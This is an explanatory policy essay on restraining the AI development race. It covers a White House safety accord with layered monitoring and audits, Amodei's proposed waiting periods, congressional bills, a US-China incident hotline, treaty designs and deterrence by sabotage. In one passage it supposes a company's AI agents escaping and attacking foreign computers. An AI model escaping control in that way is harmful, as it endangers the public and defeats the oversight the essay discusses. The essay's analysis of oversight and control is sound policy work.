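American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. A society of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

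There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case without a trial. A pact between AI companies could likewise hold back a safety measure instead of a dangerous model.

Companies can still jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all down, and Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. A company can also announce on its own that it will slow down when its rivals do. Anthropic's current policy contains promises of this kind. In a stag hunt, where each company prefers to slow down as long as the others do, such announcements might be enough if every company made one and could check that the others were keeping theirs.

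The companies' first joint commitment after the September calls came from the White House. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord asks companies that train frontier models for four layers of control:

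1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The third layer of the voluntary White House AI safety accord could bring outside evaluators into every company that signed, and the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. The auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

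The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". In game terms, the accord adds a little assurance and no penalty beyond embarrassment. A company can race at full speed without breaking it.

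### Speed limits and binding law

A law can make racing illegal or expensive for every company in a country. It also solves the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down to comply with a law have not made a private deal with each other.

In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing frontier AI development more generally. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

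Amodei's recommended speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build its successors. How much this would slow a company depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose the next model would take 90 days to build with existing systems alone, which researchers can keep using during the wait. The table gives the days needed to build it.

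| Increase in research speed from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75 | 77 | 85 | 90 |
| Twofold | 45 | 52 | 75 | 90 |
| Tenfold | 9 | 22 | 63 | 90 |

The wait slows progress only a little when a new model is slightly better at research, but slows it a great deal when progress is about to accelerate out of control. This is an advantage over a fixed cap on training, which would also slow ordinary progress.

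Amodei recommended a period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the company might extend this later. The report linked the shorter period to investors' demand for new models. The gap roughly indicates how much more restraint a company will recommend for everyone than it will accept alone.

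Anthropic did make other sacrifices. By the end of November, it had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if safety and security were still unsatisfactory. The delay, which no incident had forced, let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Six weeks is a large part of a two- or three-month lead, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement. Rivals have not publicly promised to do the same.

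Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by December 4.

| Proposal | Main difference | Weakness as a brake on the race |
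|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Relies on the regulator's evaluations and its power to block models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | A company may gain most from a model it uses internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

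The SAFE AI Act comes closest to remedying the race, because it would control the speed of development and provide inspectors whom the companies don't pay. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability raises the expected cost of a small disaster, but it cannot deter one so large that nobody could sue afterward. The Act's 18-month delay is a serious defect if Amodei is right that AI agents could threaten the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

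Congress ends its current session in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill. A new law would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves.

An American law applies only to companies that operate in the United States. It could end the race if those companies are mainly racing one another. If they are mainly afraid of China, the law gives them time only as long as the American lead lasts.

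### Between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have taken one small step together. After President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped and attacked American computers, Washington might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and Beijing could use the hotline to explain what had happened.

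Two countries can exchange messages over a hotline, but neither can use it to verify how fast the other is training new models, so it should have little effect on whether each expects the other to hold back. It may still be useful practice for governments that have cooperated very little on AI. Further progress looked uncertain within days, when Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

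Scher and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computing power used in training, track AI chips and check how owners use them, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI applications. They thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it straight away, but that better algorithms could weaken it. They also recognised that the political will did not exist.

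A treaty on mutual restraint is meant to provide both assurance and enforcement. Its inspections would be enough if every country wanted to comply and only doubted that the others would. A country that wanted to break the treaty would also need to fear a response, such as sanctions, the loss of imported chips or a renewed race. That threat is weak if the country expects to win the race before anyone can respond.

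In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggested a harsher form of enforcement, arguing that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none can hope to win by racing. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the great powers.

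In RAND's model, deterrence by sabotage reduces h, the gain from racing alone. If sabotage brought a lone racer's chance of winning back to one half, h would fall from 2 to zero, and neither country would gain anything by racing. The main attraction of deterrence is that it needs no treaty and less trust than the other remedies.

The threat of sabotage may still make distrust worse. A state preparing to sabotage its rival's data centres looks much like one preparing a first strike, which is the security dilemma Jervis described. The rival then has a reason to hide its projects and protect them better, which makes them harder to verify. AI progress is also harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, because it happens gradually and in buildings that also run ordinary services. A government would have to guess when normal research had turned into a bid for dominance, and could start a war by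 guessing wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that states already have the motive and the means for sabotage, so making the limits clear in advance is better. This is reasonable, and Katzke and Futerman also expected such attacks, but they counted them among the dangers of a race. Deterrence is more plausible as a last resort to back up an agreement with inspections than as a substitute for one.

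### The case against slowing down

Restraint also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and notes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a more advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean 20 million preventable deaths, about 0.25% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points.

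That bar is low for someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that researchers would use the year well, but high for someone who thinks the risk is negligible or that alignment research makes no progress without stronger models. Requiring a waiting period or a licence for new models would delay fewer benefits than a general ban, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing systems.

Critics such as Sacks fear that safety rules protect the companies that are already ahead. A start-up would find it harder to pay for embedded evaluators and approvals than a company that can plan to invest $1 billion in evaluation. Legislators can exempt smaller developers, but an exemption becomes dangerous once a small developer can build a frontier model cheaply. In the race models, fewer competitors usually mean less danger, so a rule that keeps newcomers out might slow the race. But it also concentrates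 power in a few companies, which would then need closer supervision.

The most serious objection is that restraint rewards cheating. If honest developers slow down and a dishonest one secretly does not, the agreement helps the developer that people should trust least. The harm depends on the size of the lead and on how quickly others discover the cheating. Suppose the front runner stops when it is eight months ahead and learns three months later that its rival has continued at its old speed. It still has about five months to respond. If it had been only two months ahead, it would already have lost the lead. An agreement between close rivals therefore needs better inspectors than one with a clear leader, and they must be in place before the slowdown begins.
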